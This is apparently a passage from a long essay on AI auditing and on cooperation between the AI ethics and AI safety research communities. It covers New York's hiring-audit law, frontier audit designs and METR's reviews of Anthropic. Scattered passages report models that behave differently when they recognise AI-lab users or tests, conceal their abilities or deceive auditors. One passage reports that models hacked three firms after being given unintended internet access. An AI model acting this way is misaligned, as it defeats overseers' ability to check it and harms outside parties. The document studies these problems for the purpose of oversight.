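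Some evidence suggests that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt describes an experiment by Transluce, the nonprofit AI lab he leads, in which researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect. Steinhardt says that researchers do not know how to solve this problem.

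In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn that developers who keep testing an advanced system against simple audits may end up training it to pass them while its underlying faults remain, though the researchers are unsure how likely this is. They also point out that auditors can miss a danger that does not yet exist. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which chained together several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this because the risk was still speculative.

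Companies may not know what their own systems have done. In August 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had reviewed its records after an announcement by OpenAI. Anthropic found that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access some months before, and that its models had then hacked three other firms. It had not noticed the hacks at the time, so an outside auditor who relied on its list of known incidents would have missed them too.

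This is a good argument against certificates of safety, and it is strongest against designs like that of Lam and colleagues, who want each audit to end in a verdict such as pass or fail. It does not rule out more modest audits. An auditor can still establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, what the results were and whether it kept adequate records. Manheim and colleagues compare this to a financial audit that finds a company insolvent, which has succeeded even though other people must decide what to do about the company.

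### Standards that go out of date

Manheim and colleagues also think that fixed audit standards can do harm. In a 2024 preprint, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, they called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful". In the version published the following year, they softened this to say that current approaches "can be" actively harmful.

Their main reason is the speed of change. In less than a year, ChatGPT changed underlying models, then gained the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit standard written for the original product would soon have been useless. A model's risks can also change while the model stays the same. One that poses no bioterrorism risk today might pose one later, when it can be combined with better biological design tools. Meanwhile, new standards accumulate, some of them inconsistent, and no one has the authority to retire the old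 ones.

If a rule sets a maximum score for bias and compliance costs money, companies have a reason to stop reducing bias once they score just below the maximum. Test questions and answers can also leak to developers. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Manheim and colleagues note that such access can invalidate a benchmark even if the developer never trains on the answers, because it can influence which version of a model the developer selects.

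They propose a permanent AI audit standards board, which would work somewhat like the board that sets American accounting standards. It would issue guidance as new questions arose, relying mainly on principles, such as openness about training data, backed by minimum rules. Working groups would deal with particular uses, such as medicine and law enforcement, and people harmed by AI would have a say alongside developers. Auditors would report the failures they found even if the company had since fixed them, because the public learns nothing about how a company works if it repairs each fault quietly.

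A board like this would address the objection that standards go out of date, but it would do less to address AI Now's objection. Manheim and colleagues concede that it would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry comes to control its regulator. They expect a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and government bodies to push for a board, a list that includes no advocacy group from either camp. Members would also have to agree on who counts as neutral. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, the movement that shaped the safety camp's priorities.

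### Reforms that stabilise and reforms that weaken

Gorz's distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms helps explain why abolitionists distrust even a well-designed audit. He developed it in the 1960s in *Strategy for Labor*, seeking a third course for the European labour movement between accepting improvements within capitalism and waiting for a revolution. A reformist reform may help the existing system last by relieving the worst complaints, while a non-reformist reform shifts power to the people it is meant for, so that they can demand more. Both may look modest, but they differ mainly in who holds more power afterwards.

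An audit can stabilise a system or give people a way to end it. Suppose that a police department hires a firm to check its face-recognition software for racial bias, and the firm reports privately to the department. If the vendor then reduces the error rate for Black faces, the audit stabilises the system, because the department can better defend its continued use of the software and residents have no more say than before. Now suppose that residents choose the auditor, that the auditor must publish the results and can consider whether the department should have the software at all, and that the contract ends unless the city council votes to renew it. Residents would then have a regular opportunity to end the programme, even if the technical tests were the same.

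The distinction is harder to apply across the two camps, because they want to weaken different things. A safety abolitionist wants to stop the race to build more capable models, while AI Now wants to reduce the power of large technology companies. A law that delayed every powerful model until auditors had spent six months examining it would slow the race. It might also leave only the few companies rich enough to wait, which would increase the power AI Now wants to reduce. The safety camp could reasonably call the law a step towards abolition, while the ethics camp could reasonably call it a concession to industry.

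### Prohibition as a basis for alliance

If audits are easily weakened, abolitionists can argue that a ban gives allies something firmer to agree on. Two groups that want to end police use of face recognition do not have to agree on an acceptable error rate, since a ban would apply at any error rate. In Sunstein's terms, such a ban is a particular outcome, whereas "independent audits" is closer to an abstract principle.

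A ban is also harder to weaken without anyone noticing. A committee can weaken an audit by raising a threshold, or an auditor can do so by omitting a test, and allies who weren't involved may never hear of it. To weaken a ban, legislators usually have to write an exception into the law, where everyone can read it. The EU AI Act, for example, bans police from using live face recognition in public places and then lists exceptions, such as searches for missing people.

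Finally, a legislature can pass a ban without the companies' cooperation, while an auditor needs documents, access to systems and time with staff. A city council, for example, can stop its police from buying a product just by voting to do so.

The argument about metrics is weaker than it looks, because a ban needs a definition. After the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, they and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition disagreed about whether predictive policing had ended or only been renamed. A ban on training very powerful models would need a threshold, perhaps an amount of computing power, and developers would have a reason to get close to it, as they do with any numerical limit. Still, deciding whether a system fits a definition is generally easier than deciding how much harm it does, so the abolitionists keep some of their advantage here.

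The larger difficulty for an alliance is that the ethics camp and the safety camp seldom want the same ban. Even if they promised to support each other's bans, a legislature could split them by offering one without the other, as it could with audits. Prohibition is therefore a better basis for an alliance than auditing only where both camps want to stop the same thing. Weapons that select human targets on their own may be such a case, though whether campaigns to ban them have held together is a historical question.

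### What bans need from audits

Reformists can reply that audits supply the evidence for bans. Birhane and colleagues collected cases that support this. Audits by civil society groups have led to moratoriums and to the abolition of some systems, and a Financial Times investigation led Microsoft to withdraw a large dataset of faces. But this reply holds mostly for audits by journalists, campaigners and researchers who chose their own targets, and much less for audits that companies commission to satisfy a law. Evidence of error can also be a weak reason for a permanent ban, since the vendor may correct the error. Three vendors shrank the gaps that Gender Shades had found, so anyone who had objected to face analysis only because of those gaps had less reason to oppose it.

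A ban also needs inspection, which undermines the claim that prohibition avoids dependence on companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To verify the slowdown, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports doubts about this plan that would apply equally to a full halt. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic could also redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

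A halt to frontier training would need auditors, who would face many of the problems that critics find in audits. Their task would probably be simpler, because they would have to establish only whether a company was training a forbidden model, not whether the model was safe. A ban on a public agency's use of a product is even easier to check, because purchases and contracts leave records. So although bans also require audits, they may be easier to enforce than a duty to be safe.

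The remaining reply is that refusing reform abandons people whom AI systems are harming now. Someone who has lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm cannot wait for a movement to abolish automated welfare decisions. This is a persuasive defence of appeals, compensation and court orders, but a weaker defence of audits, because an audit by itself gives that person nothing. In the Idaho case, a court order stopped the cuts. An audit helps when its findings reach a court or a regulator with the power to act, and abolitionists can support that use of audits without accepting that the system should continue.

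Pointing to present victims does little to persuade safety abolitionists, who are mainly trying to prevent a disaster that has not happened. A better argument for reform, for them, is that a halt may never come. If companies keep training more powerful models, an audit that catches some dangers is better than none, as long as nobody mistakes it for proof of safety.

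## How much the two research communities cooperate

An alliance over audits would draw on both research communities, so it matters whether they already work together. Two recent studies measured this. The first scored what researchers in each field write about the other, and the second traced who publishes with whom.

### What each field writes about the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who distinguished the four ways the camps can deal with each other, published their study in March 2026 and later revised it. They collected 3,555 papers dating up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier literature review and from the websites of about 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They left out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their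 arguing.

A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses that field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major theme, and 4 if they are the central topic. The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field or treats the other only as an opponent, 2 if it includes topics from both without connecting them, 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint framework or proposal.

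Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. Papers that score high on both engagement and integration are classed as critical bridging, and those that score low on both as disengaged. Papers with high engagement but low integration are classed as radical confrontation, and those with low engagement but high integration as compartmentalised coexistence.

By this measure 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. The other 163 divided as follows.

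| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were more likely to coexist with it or bridge the two. Sixty per cent of safety papers never mentioned the other field, compared with 75 per cent of ethics papers.

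The 95.4 per cent figure may overstate how estranged the fields are. Most disengaged papers are narrow technical or empirical studies, and someone writing about noisy training data has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. It is fairer to say that researchers who do mention the other field rarely do more than that.

The scores are only moderately reliable. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores where they were persuaded. Kappa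 rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent check because the researchers had read the model's explanations before revising their scores.

A small error among the disengaged papers would also matter. If the model had misplaced just 1 per cent of them, about 34 papers would move into the rare modes, equal to a fifth of the papers now in those modes.

The scoring rules also exclude some cooperation, because a paper that uses the other field's methods or topics gets no credit for engagement unless it discusses the field itself. If an ethics researcher and a safety researcher designed an audit together, their paper could not count as bridging if it never mentioned the dispute between their fields.

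### Who publishes with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked at cooperation more directly, through co-authorship. Their December 2025 study began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 that matched both as mixed.

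They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined authors in the same category. Among links between papers that shared an author, the same-category share was lower, at 71.2 per cent, because one person who writes with both camps connects many papers.

Roytburg and Miller also examined how many people connect the two camps. In a co-authorship network, a chain links two researchers who have not written together through a shared co-author or a series of co-authors. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent. (The abstract refers to 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and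 would collapse without them.

The study's control test weakens this conclusion. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random on the same network, the top 1 per cent of authors still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains, and the top 5 per cent on 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the way academics publish, with a few prolific people at the centre of the network, and has little to do with a quarrel between the two communities. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of the top 1 per cent to zero, but it did the same when the labels were shuffled.

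The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide, though the effect is small. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent in the shuffled network. But they connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from the safety field than from their own. The ethics field looks loosely connected, which may partly reflect the range of disciplines it draws on.

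The two camps are also hard to treat as closed, since 51 per cent of authors in the network counted as mixed. The keywords are a particular problem for the study of audits, because "AI auditing for safety" is on the safety list, while "algorithmic audit" and "algorithmic impact assessments" are on the ethics list. Two people who study the same kind of audit could be placed in different camps because they use different words for it.

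### Where auditing comes in

Auditing is a sizeable subject in both AI ethics and AI safety research. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers from the two fields by the remedies they discuss, they counted 153 ethics papers on internal and external audits and 150 safety papers on risk assessments and audits. The categories don't match exactly, since the ethics list has a separate heading for risk and impact assessments, with another 119 papers.

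Papers that address the other field do give attention to auditing, but there are very few of them. A language model sorted the arguments of the 163 papers in the rare modes into fifteen themes. As mentioned earlier, it placed arguments from 13 of the 38 bridging safety papers under public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 bridging ethics papers and 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confront the safety field.

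These numbers are not enough to conclude that safety researchers are offering cooperation on audits and ethics researchers are declining it. Three more ethics papers would have raised the ethics share from 5 to 19 per cent. When all the rare modes are combined, none of the fifteen themes differed significantly between the two fields. The oversight theme is also broader than auditing, because it includes incident reporting, controls on high-risk development and the expertise of government agencies. The narrower topic of independent oversight and auditing appears in about 20 of the 163 papers, 9 of which are bridging papers.

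Those 20 papers come from both fields, so nearly all of the 153 ethics papers on audits must be among the disengaged. These papers are about how to audit hiring tools, face recognition or credit scoring, and had no need to mention the loss of control over AI. The ethics camp therefore developed its large audit literature without the safety camp in mind.

This probably explains the lopsided numbers better than any reluctance to cooperate. Safety researchers came later to the idea that outsiders should inspect AI companies, and those who argue for it can draw on an established ethics literature. An ethics researcher who wants to connect the two fields may see no need to argue for audits, which her colleagues have studied for years, and may write instead about whose values a system should follow. Around 31 per cent of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning of this kind, compared with 10 per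 cent of disengaged papers. When ethics researchers do discuss oversight in the same paper as AI safety, they may well be arguing that regulators should attend to the systems already in use.

If this is right, both camps are interested in auditing but have hardly begun to discuss it with each other. That would be a weaker starting point for cooperation than the similar totals suggest. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher may each have published ten papers on audits without ever debating what an auditor should do first.

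Doubts about what tests can prove are more evenly shared. Among papers in the rare modes, 75 per cent of those from ethics and 76 per cent of those from safety argued that claims about an AI system's safety need better evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the largest opportunity for bridging in a joint account of what evaluations can establish. But here too the camps tend to make the argument separately. The theme's most common topic, evaluations and benchmarks, appears in 67 per cent of coexistence papers, 49 per cent of bridging papers and 34 per cent of confrontational ones.

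### Joint papers on auditing

A few groups with members from different institutions have worked on auditing, and their papers show more exactly who cooperates. Assigning an author to a camp is a matter of judgement. The list of laboratories that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to find safety papers is a rough guide, though it includes large companies, such as Meta, whose staff also work on many other subjects.

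*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) addresses the legal risk of testing a model without its developer's permission. Leading companies' terms of service forbid users to provoke many kinds of harmful output, which testers have to do. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others chose milder subjects to avoid trouble, according to informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but applicants who knew OpenAI employees seemed more likely to be accepted.

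The paper asks companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Companies could keep criminals from claiming the same protection by letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or by offering a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts they suspend.

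Both camps could use these protections. The paper's examples of harm range from biased output and non-consensual sexual images to help with weapons of mass destruction. But few of its 23 authors obviously represent either camp. Most were university researchers in machine learning, security and law, from institutions such as MIT, Princeton and Stanford. One worked at EleutherAI, an open research group on the list of safety laboratories. Another, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, came from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA). When ARVA supported the accompanying open letter, it cited a report by the Algorithmic Justice League, an ethics organisation, on bounties for finding algorithmic harms.

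According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter. In July 2023 several companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later few had kept the promise. The 2025 brief by Klyman and colleagues, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that protection was still incomplete.

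In October 2024, researchers behind the proposal, from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, held a workshop with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records what the speakers said. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, complained that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves. Raji, the ethics reformist, said auditors lack protection against retaliation and called for a ban on some uses of AI. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said legal protections written for security testing need to explicitly cover tests for bias and discrimination. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also spoke, but nobody spoke for a nonprofit devoted to catastrophic risk.

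The following March, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a paper with 34 authors on what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. A researcher who discovers one may tell only one developer, although the same flaw often affects other companies' models. Under the proposal, the researcher would fill in a standard report that describes the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and, where relevant, how often it occurs. A new coordination centre would send the report to every affected developer, distributor and agency, and to the public after a delay. Companies would also pay rewards for finding safety and trustworthiness flaws, whereas many existing bounty schemes cover only security.

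This time the range of participants was wider. The 24 organisations whose staff helped write the paper include the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belongs to the safety camp, and Humane Intelligence and Mozilla, whose work on accountability is closer to ethics. Hugging Face, Google, Microsoft, the child-protection group Thorn and several computer-security organisations also took part. The list includes ten of the twelve organisations represented by the workshop's speakers, all but OpenAI and the US cybersecurity agency. This overlap is a sign of repeated joint work, the first of the four tests of durability. However, the most consistent partners were universities, technology companies and security specialists. They brought a working model from software security, where outsiders have long reported flaws under agreed rules.

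The clearest contribution from the safety camp is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes auditors by the access they have. With black-box access, an auditor can only put questions to a system and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the system's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

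Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access, who can query a system and see its outputs but not inspect its workings, can be misled. Nobody can try every possible input, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the fault. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. With fuller access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and can retrain a model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally display. Because companies worry that their models could be stolen, the paper suggests letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more weight on black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because such access shows how the actual system behaves and carries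 fewer risks than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be the minimum for an informative audit and still be too little for a rigorous one.

The black-box paper had 21 authors. Three worked at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and two had posts at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Another was Max Tegmark of MIT, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The paper appeared at FAccT, one of the two main ethics conferences, and cites Raji's work on the limits of existing audits. A largely safety-camp group thus made its case for stronger audits at an ethics conference, which is good evidence that the subject can interest both camps, though not that they did the work together.

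The paper also shows a weakness in the count of bridging papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers by venue, so they counted anything in the FAccT proceedings as an ethics paper, whoever wrote it. Their 21 ethics papers that bridge the fields may therefore include some by safety researchers.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt to bring both camps into one institution. It grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with the association, a steering committee under Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. Russell is a computer scientist and a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI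 systems act as people intend.

The association also includes people and organizations from outside the safety camp. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate, and Helen McElhinney, who directs the CDAC Network, sits on the association's first council. She chairs a working group on transparency and the "right to know", which is closely related to auditing.

Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants through the association's 2026 conference and interviewed 17 of them at length. Several welcomed a meeting that brought the disciplines together but thought it still leaned towards safety. One governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another interviewee said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller, who are otherwise enthusiastic about the association, noticed that its call for papers still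 tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Of the survey's 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one area of research, but technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines significantly less often than those in governance or in the study of AI's social effects. Some interviewees thought that the fields had similar goals and that meeting the right people was the harder problem. One philosopher of AI said it was difficult to find experts in human-centred AI to work with.

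Most of the people who expressed these views had chosen to attend a conference on both safety and ethics, and the interviewees had volunteered for a further conversation. Researchers who want nothing to do with the other camp are unlikely to be among them. If even this group found the bridging superficial, cooperation in the wider fields is probably weaker.

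## Whether one kind of audit can serve both camps

The joint papers on auditing deal mostly with the conditions auditors work under, such as access to models and protection from lawsuits, and much less with the tests themselves. Two kinds of audit already take place, and their work could overlap. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, which address a classic concern of the ethics camp. Safety researchers mostly want audits of the companies that build frontier models.

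### A bias audit in New York

New York's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that these employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit report on their website and notify applicants that they use the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or the result.

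The auditor starts with records of how the tool treated applicants and groups the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool decides who advances, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate (the number who advanced divided by the number who applied) and uses those rates to calculate the impact ratios described earlier.

Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. That is below 0.80, the usual threshold under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But the city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

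Even this simple calculation leaves some doubt. If the 400 applicants are a random sample of the people the tool will judge, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.55 to 0.88. The auditor can be fairly confident that the tool favours men, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores the rest of the distribution. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, for example, 50 of each could score above the median while men took all of the top 20 places. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1, but an employer who interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

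Missing data can hide a disparity too. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that accounting for applicants whose sex or race was unknown could put many tools below four-fifths. Suppose the tool had advanced 80 of the 200 women, for a ratio of 0.80, and had also rejected 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women would be 80/250, or 0.32, and the ratio would fall to 0.64.

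The law also leaves auditors much discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, it does not specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring decision, including the manager who reads the scores. Lam and colleagues used this discretion to go beyond the law's requirements. Their criteria for a New York audit cover the company's governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratios, because they think mathematical measures alone cannot capture the effects of bias. Governance and risk assessment are also the parts of a bias audit that most resemble an audit of a frontier developer.

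### How few employers published audits

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool does. Two companies could use identical software and have different legal duties. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer might not use such a tool, or might have paid for an audit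 and decided that publishing it was too risky.

That last choice could be rational. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.70 would give the plaintiff early evidence. The same incentive may also explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright's team found were above 0.80.

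Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, much of it automated. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody can check whether a tool has become fairer.

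The city did little to close these gaps. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had relied on complaints, but applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. It has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

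The ethics camp now has a mandatory third-party audit in New York, with a defined measure (the impact ratio) and a duty to publish the results, but it still cannot tell whether hiring there has become less discriminatory. Most of the trouble comes from the law's scope and enforcement rather than the impact ratio. A law on frontier models could have the same faults if it let developers decide whether they were covered.

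### An audit of a frontier developer

A frontier audit examines a whole company. Brundage and colleagues published a design for one in January 2026, for the launch of the institute AVERI. Under this design, auditors check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination is not one of the four headings, although a biased recommendation could arguably count as unintended behaviour.

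The auditors begin by negotiating access. They need the models, including versions without safety filters, because a test of the filtered product cannot show what would happen if the filters failed. They also need to interview staff and read incident reports and records of the company's decisions and computing use. Models that the company uses only internally can also cause harm, so testing its public products is not enough.

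Next, the auditors test for dangerous capabilities. They give the model tasks that the developer has not seen, such as writing code to exploit a security flaw, and try to draw out abilities it does not readily show. They may also repeat some of the developer's own tests to check whether the developer ran them as described and reported the unfavourable results too.

Finally, auditors review the company's argument that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The argument is a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment did exist. Auditors have to judge how well the evidence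 supports each claim, and how much of the conclusion would still hold if one were false.

Audits of this kind vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels do not grade the company, and a very thorough audit could conclude that a company is dangerous.

| Level | Length and access | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
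|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, test logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
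| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. The two highest levels need technology that does not yet exist, though in their view AAL-4 might be feasible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They gave the cost figures with "very high uncertainty".

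### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

A hiring tool produces the outcome an auditor wants to measure every time it judges an applicant, so a few hundred records are informative. An auditor of a frontier model is often looking for something that happens very rarely, and may finish the tests without seeing it once.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For large *n* this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

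After 300 runs without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to roughly 1.6 in 10,000.

Even the lower figure may be too high. If people used the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is usable help with a biological weapon.

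The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and for catastrophic risks they often don't. Someone who wants a model to help with an attack will keep rewording the request until something works, so the auditor needs the failure rate for a determined attacker, not a random user. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in all 30,000 runs than it would in real use. The runs may not be independent either, and 30,000 variations on ten prompts provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests would.

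This is why frontier audits rely heavily on the company's safety argument. If a model clearly cannot carry out an attack, the auditor does not have to estimate how often it would try. That evidence no longer applies when a more capable model arrives.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed recent examples come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's August report. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that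 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A pass-or-fail certificate would have left out most of this. A "pass" would have described July's models accurately but misled readers about the methods, which matter more for future models.

The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did none of the direct testing that even AAL-1 includes. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

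In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team more access than before, similar to an employee's. Critics of this arrangement, as described earlier, expect the auditors to grow too close to the staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

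The next two publications show what the extra access made possible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the risk from AI systems that automate research, the evaluators again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement about a specific commitment is the sort of finding that audits are meant to produce.

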